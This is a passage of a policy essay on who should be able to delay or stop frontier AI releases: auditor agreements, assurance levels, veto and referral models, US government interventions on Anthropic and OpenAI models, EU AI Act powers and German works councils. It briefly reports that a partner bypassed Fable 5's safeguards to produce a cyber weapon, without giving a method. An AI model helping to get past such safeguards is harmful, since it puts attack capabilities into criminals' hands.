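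Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, which may have made him judge the company more harshly, but he knew better than most how such an investigation works. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams in many cases. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than what METR had proposed in October.

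OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

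This isn't the access an employee has, though OpenAI may well be right that it is deep. An employee who suspects a problem can ask a colleague about it without telling management first. Staff who know about a safety failure may also be reluctant to describe it to an assessor if the company has to be involved. Mowshowitz seems right to welcome the agreements while saying they don't meet the pledge.

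### How much a right to publish achieves

METR's separate assessment of Anthropic, which began before the October agreement, illustrates the difficulty with redactions. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

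Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining exactly what had sped up the research could help other companies go faster too. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR. Someone outside Anthropic who could read the unredacted version would be a useful check on both the company and METR.

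METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Few companies would let an outsider write this about them. But the review appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July, and METR couldn't make Anthropic act on it. If Anthropic had published the models' weights in July, the review would have come too late to affect that decision.

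### Assurance levels and failed audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a more uniform system. They define an audit as one in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information and be independent of the company. Independence is difficult if the company chooses and pays the auditor.

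The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest involves continuous verification that could detect a developer trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Such levels would make it easier to compare the 2026 agreements, in which "deep access" has no fixed meaning.

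An assurance level rates the audit, not the developer, so a very thorough audit could have very bad results. Under the proposal, a failed audit wouldn't by itself stop a release. Customers might buy from someone else, insurers might charge more, and a regulator might step in if it had the power. The water company from the earlier examples would benefit only if one of these groups reacted in time.

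### What the law adds

Developers can refuse to invite auditors, or invite them on their own terms. A legal requirement for audits, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, would take away that choice. But a bad audit report would stop a release only if the law also required developers to pass the audit before release.

An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have had a defence if someone sued over harm the model caused. A developer could still have released an uncertified model, but without this defence. The defence would make a certifier's mistakes more harmful to the public. If a certifier wrongly approved the flaw-finding system, criminals might use it to wreck the pumps, and the water company would probably lose its lawsuit against the developer.

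California's AB 1405, introduced the same year, would require AI auditors to register with the state and give people a way to report misconduct by auditors. This might make a negative finding more credible, but the bill wouldn't make it binding.

Under federal drafts, private bodies called "independent verification organisations" would check developers. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, later a founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposed a similar system. A government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators, and companies would have to buy services from one of them. A verification organisation could block a release only if the law required its approval first. It would then have a binding veto, which none of the 2026 agreements contains.

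### The case for a binding veto

An auditor with a veto can stop a release however anyone else reacts. A published warning works if customers, courts or politicians take it seriously and the developer cares what they do. A company that is short of money or afraid of losing to a rival may release the system despite the warning.

A veto would also strengthen the auditor's position inside the company. If OpenAI won't let Apollo speak to an employee, Apollo can complain in its report. With a veto, Apollo could withhold approval until the conversation took place, and OpenAI would probably allow it.

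A veto would also let the auditor act on evidence that it isn't allowed to publish. Suppose three engineers tell Apollo that the safeguards failed in tests, and OpenAI declines to confirm this. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but readers won't learn what the engineers said. With a veto, Apollo could refuse the release without revealing what they said. It could also refuse for a bad reason, so someone with access to the confidential evidence would have to be able to review the refusal.

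### Payment by the developer

If a developer pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to approve. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there and found that, under the usual system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

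The researchers assigned auditors to a random half of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. AI auditors probably face much the same temptation to please the client, but checking their work would be more difficult because AI tests are harder to repeat than measurements of smoke.

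Giving a privately paid auditor a veto doesn't remove this temptation. In the European Union, makers of high-risk medical devices need a certificate from a private body that they choose and pay. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV could have refused the certificate, but it didn't know about the silicone because PIP hid it during announced inspections.

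Developers could also look for a lenient auditor. In the earlier model of judges who make independent mistakes, each judge approved a harmful system 15.9 per cent of the time. If a developer could ask four auditors and use whichever answer it liked best, it would get a harmful system approved about half the time.

AI companies have handled payment for evaluations in different ways. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture will find it hard to criticize such an important partner severely. METR takes no payment for its risk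 assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, and it could lose both if it became unwelcome.

### Liability, mandate and numbers

A binding veto would also make the auditor responsible for the result. A developer could sue over a mistaken veto that cost it billions, and victims could sue over a mistaken approval. No auditor could pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. A cautious firm would therefore block almost every release or decline the work. A legislature could protect auditors from lawsuits, but protection that covered carelessness would give them less reason to be careful. Protecting honest findings while leaving auditors liable for fraud and gross negligence seems a fair compromise, though most victims of a mistaken approval would get no compensation from the auditor.

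A private auditor also has no public mandate to decide how much danger is acceptable. This objection is much weaker if a legislature has already made that decision and the auditor only has to establish the facts. For example, a law could prohibit developers from releasing a system that can break into a common type of pump controller until utilities have repaired their controllers.

The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to fix. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an error in its methods could affect both assessments. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent only six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

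Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams backed by decades of practice, and that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He sells security services, but his concern about numbers is reasonable. If every release needed the consent of one of a few small organisations, releases would be delayed, or the auditors would approve systems they hadn't had time to examine.

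Developers may also hire auditing firms' best people or try to buy the firms. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Another firm might accept such an offer, and it could then hardly keep a veto over its new owner's releases.

### A negative finding that triggers a pause

These problems make it a bad idea to give private auditors a veto at present. But an auditor's finding could still have legal consequences. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, doesn't accept a public company's annual accounts if the auditor's opinion is adverse. The auditor only gives an opinion, and the regulator's rules determine what the company can't do as a result.

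A negative finding could pause an AI release for a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and send the auditor's unredacted report to a regulator. The regulator could then permit the release, set conditions or refuse it. The developer could protect its trade secrets from the public and its rivals without hiding evidence from the regulator, which could also check whether the redactions in the public version were justified.

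The threshold for a referral has to be low. In the earlier model, a harmful system has a value of −1 and a beneficial one +1, and each judge's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the auditor refers a system to a regulator whenever it thinks the system does more harm than good, and the regulator runs its own tests and makes independent errors of the same size.

| Rule | Harmful system released | Beneficial system withheld |
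|---|---|---|
| Auditor has a veto | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Auditor refers estimates below 0 | 29% | 2.5% |
| Auditor refers estimates below 1 | 17.8% | 7.9% |

With a threshold of 0, more of the harmful systems are released than under a veto, because the regulator can overturn the auditor's correct refusals but never reviews its mistaken approvals. If the auditor refers every system with an estimate below 1, only slightly more of the harmful systems are released than under a veto, and half as many beneficial ones are withheld. However, half of the beneficial systems then have to wait for the regulator. The regulator could make even better decisions by combining the auditor's results with its own.

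The law would have to define a negative finding. Dangerous capabilities that the legislature has listed should count, and so should a refusal to give the auditor the access it needs. Otherwise a developer could avoid a bad report by withholding the information the auditor would need to write one. Under this rule, a developer that kept auditors away from its staff would have to explain why to the regulator before releasing anything.

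The regulator should also choose the auditor and pay it from a fund that all developers pay into, as in the Gujarat experiment. An auditor that dislikes a release might still exaggerate the danger, but on its own it could delay the release by at most 30 days. If the regulator missed its deadline, only a hosted system could go ahead by default, so the regulator needs enough staff to read the reports and the legal power to act on them.

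## Government powers to delay, restrict or stop a release

In the spring and summer of 2026, the US government restricted access to three of Anthropic's models and one series of OpenAI's, although Congress had never passed a law on who may approve or refuse an AI release. Officials used a private refusal, an export-control letter and a request, and the company complied each time.

### The Mythos Preview refusal and Executive Order 14409

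Anthropic had limited its model Mythos Preview to the US government and a few dozen firms. According to Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026), Anthropic wanted to give more companies access, but the White House said no. The European Union had been pressing Anthropic to include important European firms, and Anthropic was willing. Mowshowitz doubts that the White House had any legal authority over this, but thinks Anthropic would have been unwise to test that by going ahead. He can't tell whether officials were worried about security or wanted to punish the Europeans.

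He also reports an objection from the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who says that this refusal may have done little harm, but that informal and arbitrary decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour well-connected companies.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, he had scrapped a plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers relative to China. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a shorter, voluntary procedure. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development. The developer can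 then give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

The order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release, though many descriptions get this slightly wrong. A developer could give the model to the government in March, to banks and utilities in April and to everyone else in July.

In the earlier example of the flaw-finding system, the government could review the developer's proposal but not refuse it. The order expressly authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so neither a developer who considers a review unfair nor a water company that considers it careless can use the order to sue. Just Security, an online law journal, points out that the president couldn't lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without a statute authorising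 it.

The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might escape review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order does not define "covered frontier model", and that the review could miss risks if it is too short or if major developers decline to take part.

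The order has some value for the people at risk. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs. These measures could protect the water company's pumps more than a month of secret testing would. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* makes another point in the order's favour, that a workable mandatory regime would first need a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities.

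### The export-control letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners, but had much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to Mondaq, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

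The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells an individual company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Officials had mostly used these letters to block shipments of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the government doesn't publish them and that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that such letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need.

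The legal basis was weak. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but barred nearly all foreigners. It also relied on the idea that letting a foreigner use a model "releases" the technology. But a user who sends a prompt gets an answer and never sees the weights or source code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as outside the export rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

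The department could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers, which Anthropic has often complained about. But foreigners can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with a lot of effort, and the export rules still don't treat giving them the program as a release of the source code. Rozenshtein thought the legal theory was at least plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled information. He wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models and not any category of answers.

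The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former chief White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon) had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, that the result amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws.

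Anthropic later tested its account. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. It also reports that every model Anthropic tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could show how to exploit the one flaw for which Fable had done so. If so, the order kept almost nothing from attackers, who could use another model, while security teams lost a good tool for repairs. But Anthropic ran these tests and had a strong interest in this result. It says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement is better evidence, though it is still reported by Anthropic.

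On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Users got Fable back on 1 July, which is why some sources count 18 days and others 19. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In a letter cited by the German broadcaster DW, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

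R Street calls the letter the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had ruled out, though it was technically a recall because Fable was already public. It is more worrying for developers that Anthropic had already let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Evidently, cooperating with a voluntary review does not assure a developer that officials won't intervene later.

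Anthropic didn't challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. The Next Web (2026) reports that, eleven days after the models became unavailable, the legal technology company Legion asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside. A customer could therefore go to court, but no ruling came in time to restore anyone's access.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch.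 Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes that report as evidence that government approval had become normal practice. The centre, a left-leaning group and harsh critic of the administration, concedes that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos.

The executive order had set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials said they had met the deadline but wouldn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the biggest companies knew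 the rules and their smaller competitors didn't. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Outsiders know about the review only from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarises an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that the review covers only closed models. If this is true, the government exempts open models even though their developers, unlike those of closed models, can't reverse a release. The government may have a reason for this, such as a judgement that open models aren't yet as dangerous, but a single release could make that judgement out of date.

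The same sources said that a company's own employees can make only limited use of a new model during the 30 days. That limit would be useful because the break-in at Hugging Face involved models that OpenAI hadn't released.

| Intervention | Legal basis | Criteria | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to widen access to Mythos Preview | None stated | None published | None known | None known |
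| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary participation | Classified benchmark | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No enforceable rights under the order |
| Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control law, in dispute | None published | None; lifted after 18 days | Lawsuit by a customer |
| Limited start of GPT-5.6 | Government request | None published | None known; broad launch approved after 12 days | None known |

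### Formal right and informal pressure

A government has a formal right to stop a release if the law specifies who may stop it, on what grounds and by what procedure, and requires the developer to obey. Under informal pressure, a developer complies because of something else the government could do to it. OpenAI had no legal duty to limit GPT-5.6, but two weeks earlier it had seen the government shut down a rival's best models in an evening.

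Such a threat can have the same effect as a veto. In the earlier example, a full release was worth 10 to the developer, a limited release 6 and a hold nothing. Suppose officials ask for a limited release, and the developer thinks they will shut the system down with probability q if it ignores them. A full release is then worth 10(1 − q), which is less than 6 if q is more than 0.4. A developer that sees a 50 per cent chance of a shutdown will therefore agree to the limited release, as it would if the government had a veto.

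OpenAI may have had better reasons to comply. It said this was the best way to work with the administration towards wider access, and it may have shared some of the government's concerns. Outsiders cannot tell how much the threat mattered. This is a serious fault of informal pressure, because when a company agrees to a request, there is no official decision for a customer, competitor or court to examine.

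Informal pressure also has no built-in limits. A statute on cyberattacks would let officials refuse a model because of what it can do to a computer network, but an official with informal leverage can ask for anything. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block a laboratory's revenue could demand concessions that start out reasonable and end up restricting speech.

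The suspicion is stronger in Anthropic's case because the company was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk". A court temporarily blocked those sanctions. When the export letter arrived, the defence secretary publicly celebrated, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This does not prove that the Commerce Department acted out of revenge, but the department could have answered the accusation easily if it had been required to publish its criteria and apply them to every developer.

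### De Mooy's five questions

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review models with advanced cyber capabilities before release, as they have long done with other technologies with both civilian and military uses. She asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about the review.

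The first issue is which models the government's power covers. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict whether a model will be covered before it finishes training. Export rules once specified the encryption key length that brought a product under control, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The usual measure for AI is the amount of computation used in training. This is easy to check in advance, but a developer can stay under the limit and then make the model more dangerous with further training that takes little computation. De Mooy would therefore use a computation limit only to decide which models need a closer look. Under the executive order, a developer can ask the NSA whether its own model is covered, but its customers and competitors can't work this out for themselves.

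Her second question is how long the review can last and what happens at the end. The order sets a maximum of 30 days, but De Mooy says the GPT-5.6 episode showed that nobody had defined when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension or what happens after they end. She wants the release to go ahead unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. That default suits a hosted system but not published weights.

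The third issue is who gets early access. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100, and no one has published how they were chosen. She calls this industrial policy without accountability. Who gets access may matter more than how long the review lasts, because only an approved bank can repair its software weeks before criminals get a comparable tool.

The framework appears to offer nothing on appeals, the subject of De Mooy's fourth question. She wants the developer to receive a written explanation with only narrow redactions, a clear statement of what it must do to get the restriction lifted, and the right to appeal to a different authority. The letter about Fable met none of these conditions. But her list gives rights only to developers, so a utility couldn't appeal against the approval of a dangerous model.

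De Mooy's last question is what the public will learn. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. She asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and for prompt notice whenever a review ends in a restriction. If officials fail to report, she would have an inspector general or Congress intervene, and eventually let the programme expire unless Congress renews it.

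There are good reasons to classify test questions, results and technical details. Publishing a test of whether a model can break into a power grid would show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about. Companies also have to trust officials with details that rivals and foreign spies would want. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting this material in federal systems makes those systems a target. These reasons hardly justify hiding the list of outcomes, the deadlines or the route of appeal, because that information wouldn't help an attacker break into a system.

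### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission formal power over many of the same models. A developer doesn't need approval before offering a general-purpose model in Europe. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

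The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate the model if they aren't enough or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so, it may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. A developer that ignores a request to act risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can take the matter to the EU's courts.

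This procedure does much better on De Mooy's questions. The threshold is public, the law specifies who decides, and a court can overturn the decision. However, the developer releases the model before the Commission acts, so the model stays on the market if the Commission does nothing. That may be good enough for a hosted model, but a recall can't retrieve published weights.

The Commission also can't make a developer offer a model to Europeans, so its powers to restrict and recall models didn't help European firms that wanted Mythos Preview.

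### Proposals in Congress

The events of the summer persuaded people with quite different politics that Congress should write a proper law. Anthropic said in its statement on Fable that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived. He wanted it to include outside assessment of the model and protection against political favouritism.

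*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report about a bill that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models, and had published no text by 14 September.

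Anthropic has drafted a narrower bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek to block a release, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the danger exceeded stated thresholds of harm. Another bill would give the government 45 days of access to a model before release. These procedures could lead to different decisions even if they all used the same tests.

| Rule | Who moves first | Who has to make the case | If nobody acts |
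|---|---|---|---|
| Approval regulation, as for drugs | Developer applies | Developer | No release |
| 45 days of access | Developer hands over the model | Nobody, if access is all the government gets | Release after 45 days |
| Senate draft | Government blocks | Company must sue; standard of proof not public | Release |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department goes to a judge | Commerce Department | Release |
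| EU AI Act | Commission acts, usually after release | Commission | Model stays on the market |

If the government has a right to access an AI system but no right to refuse its release, it can learn that the system is dangerous and still be unable to stop the developer from releasing it. Tests might show on day 30 that the system can take over water pumps, and the developer could still release it on day 46. Officials would have to quickly find another power to stop the release, which is how the Commerce Department came to stretch export law.

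Under the Senate draft, a release stays blocked while the company sues, unless the court lifts the block in the meantime. If the lawsuit takes six months, an official who is wrong about the danger can keep the system off the market for that long. Under Anthropic's draft, the department has to win in court before it can block a release, so a developer might publish the weights while the judge is reading the evidence.

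One solution would be to let the regulator stop a release on its own authority for a short time, perhaps two weeks, and require it to convince a judge to extend the stop. A mistaken official could then cause only a short delay, and a developer couldn't rush out a release before a court could rule. The Center for American Progress supports a similar temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly an override by Congress.

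Anthropic prefers a high burden of proof, which would serve its own interests. Judges are good at checking whether officials have followed the law and given honest reasons, but they know less about AI than CAISI does. If the department had to prove that a catastrophe was likely, it would lose most cases, because nobody can prove that about a system nobody has used yet. The law should require it to prove something that tests can show, such as the model's ability to break into a common type of pump controller.

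The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, this could remove some rules that states now use against developers after something has gone wrong. Outsiders could lose an existing remedy in exchange for a federal power that officials might never use.

The White House Accord of September 2026 gives the government no right to refuse a release. The large AI companies that signed it made voluntary promises about their internal controls and outside assessment. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced, because the members elected in November take their seats that day.

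### The free-speech objection

A prior restraint is a government order that stops people from saying or publishing something, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of such orders because a censor can suppress an idea before anyone can judge it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same problem. In the 1990s, officials used export controls on encryption software to stop private developers from publishing improvements in computer security. The EFF challenged those controls and helped establish that computer code, which people use to share knowledge and ideas, is speech under the First Amendment.

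Courts have since distinguished between what code expresses and what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. The flaw-finding system similarly gives people a way to enter other people's computers, and a rule against providing that would not concern opinions.

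This reply is good but incomplete. A language model also writes essays, answers questions about elections and explains chemistry, and an order that blocks the model blocks all of these uses. A court could reasonably ask why the government couldn't demand a filter for cyberattacks instead. A filter ended the dispute in the Fable case.

The objection is stronger for published weights than for a hosted service. Publishing weights resembles publishing a book, and export rules already exempt software that is widely available to the public. Selling access to a model on the developer's own computers is closer to an ordinary business service. Unfortunately, the law may therefore give developers the most protection for publishing weights, which nobody can reverse. To stop such a release, a government would need strong evidence of a specific danger.

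*Governing AI R&D* (2025) replies to the objection that a licensing scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. The Supreme Court imposed much the same conditions on film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The EFF's position is closer to this than its language suggests, because it accepts that the real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation and objects most strongly to controls that officials impose without clear and fair standards.

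The letter about Fable would fail this test. Its legal standard didn't fit the order, the company had 90 minutes to respond, and the government didn't have to persuade anybody. A statute could meet the conditions if it listed the dangerous capabilities and didn't cover the model's opinions. It should also require officials to give a judge written reasons, even when part of the evidence is secret. An official who wanted to block a model for its answers about the president would then have to claim that it had a dangerous capability, such as breaking into pump controllers, and the developer could show the judge that it didn't.

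## Workers, local communities and the public as holders of a right

An official who reviews an AI release acts for people who may never hear about the decision. In a few other fields, the people affected by a technology, or representatives close to them, have held some of the power to decide. For example, German employees can delay software their employer wants to install, and a Finnish municipality could have refused a nuclear waste repository.

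### German works councils

A works council is a committee that employees elect to represent them at their workplace. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026), by the economists Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer, reports that any German establishment with at least five employees may have a works council, and that these councils cover about 40 per cent of German workers.

A works council's strongest right is co-determination, which means the employer can't act without the council's consent. Germany's Works Constitution Act requires this consent before an employer installs or uses equipment meant for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. In *Can the works council act as an employer?*, the law firm Noerr explains that the Federal Labour Court applies the rule to any device suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. That includes much ordinary software. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung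 und KI* gives the example of the AI assistant Copilot, which can write meeting minutes and so record who said what.

If the two sides can't agree, either can take the matter to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a labour court appoints an independent chair if the two sides can't agree on one. The chair abstains from the first vote. If that vote is tied, the committee discusses the matter again and the chair takes part in a second vote. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement, and either side has two weeks to challenge it in court on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers.

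A works council can't guarantee that the software stays out, because its members on the committee need the chair's vote. The employer needs that vote too, so neither side can easily hold out for unreasonable terms. The works council can guarantee only a delay, since the employer has to wait for an agreement or a ruling.

*Datenschutz und Leistungs- und Verhaltenskontrolle* describes a case from the state of Hesse in which a company that stores and delivers online orders wanted to introduce an IT system that ran on an affiliate's servers in the United States. When negotiations failed, the committee allowed the system but let the company use it for monitoring only in particular circumstances, and required it to tell the works council about any checks it made. The works council thought these terms too weak and went to court. It lost twice, most recently in December 2024, when the appeal court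 held that co-determination didn't give it the power to enforce data-protection law.

The Hamburg Labour Court considered whether the right covers generative AI. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) report that a medical technology company let its employees use ChatGPT through private accounts they paid for themselves. The works council asked for a temporary injunction to stop this, and the court refused on 16 January 2024. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* explains that the employer couldn't see who used ChatGPT, when or for what, so the court didn't regard it as a monitoring device. The court also found no concrete threat to employees' mental health. The works council still had a right to information and consultation before the company introduced AI, but this right didn't let it block the decision.

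The Hamburg ruling might well have been different if the company had provided the accounts, because the company could then have seen how employees used them. Workers' power over the same model can therefore depend on who provides the account. The works council was probably more worried about jobs than about monitoring, but possible job losses don't trigger this right. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises employers to check each system separately, since not every AI tool triggers every right.

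The Act does help works councils with their lack of expertise. If a council has to assess the use of AI, the law treats an outside expert's advice as necessary, so the employer can't argue that the council should manage without it. Public offices have separate staff councils, and the federal law on those contains no comparable AI provisions. Some observers want the legislature to add them (Zöllner 2024, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*).

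The law firm Luther complains that some works councils obstruct software merely to exercise their rights. The conciliation committee limits this obstruction because it can overrule an unreasonable refusal. But the Act requires the committee to act "without delay" without setting a specific deadline, so an employer in a hurry may concede something just to avoid the wait.

### Workers on company boards

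German workers also elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones, where the shareholders' side can break a tie. These boards appoint and dismiss the executives and often have to approve major investments.

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that if workers had seats on company boards, they would use up their firm's assets and investors would stop supplying capital. A change in German law made it possible to test this prediction. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the board seats. The reform abolished this rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones.

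*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared corporations founded in the two years before the reform with those founded in the two years after it. It also used limited liability companies, whose rules hadn't changed, to check for other differences between older and younger firms. Corporations with worker directors paid comparable workers an estimated 0.4 to 2.3 per cent more, and the simplest comparisons ruled out a difference above about 4 per cent.

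The study found no sign that investors withdrew. Fixed assets per worker were roughly 56 to 80 per cent higher in the firms with worker directors, though the estimates are so imprecise that the true difference could be close to zero. Output per worker was 2 to 8 per cent higher, with a standard error of 11 or 12 percentage points, so the study doesn't show whether worker directors made firms more productive. It provides much stronger evidence that they didn't cause a large rise in wages or a collapse in investment.

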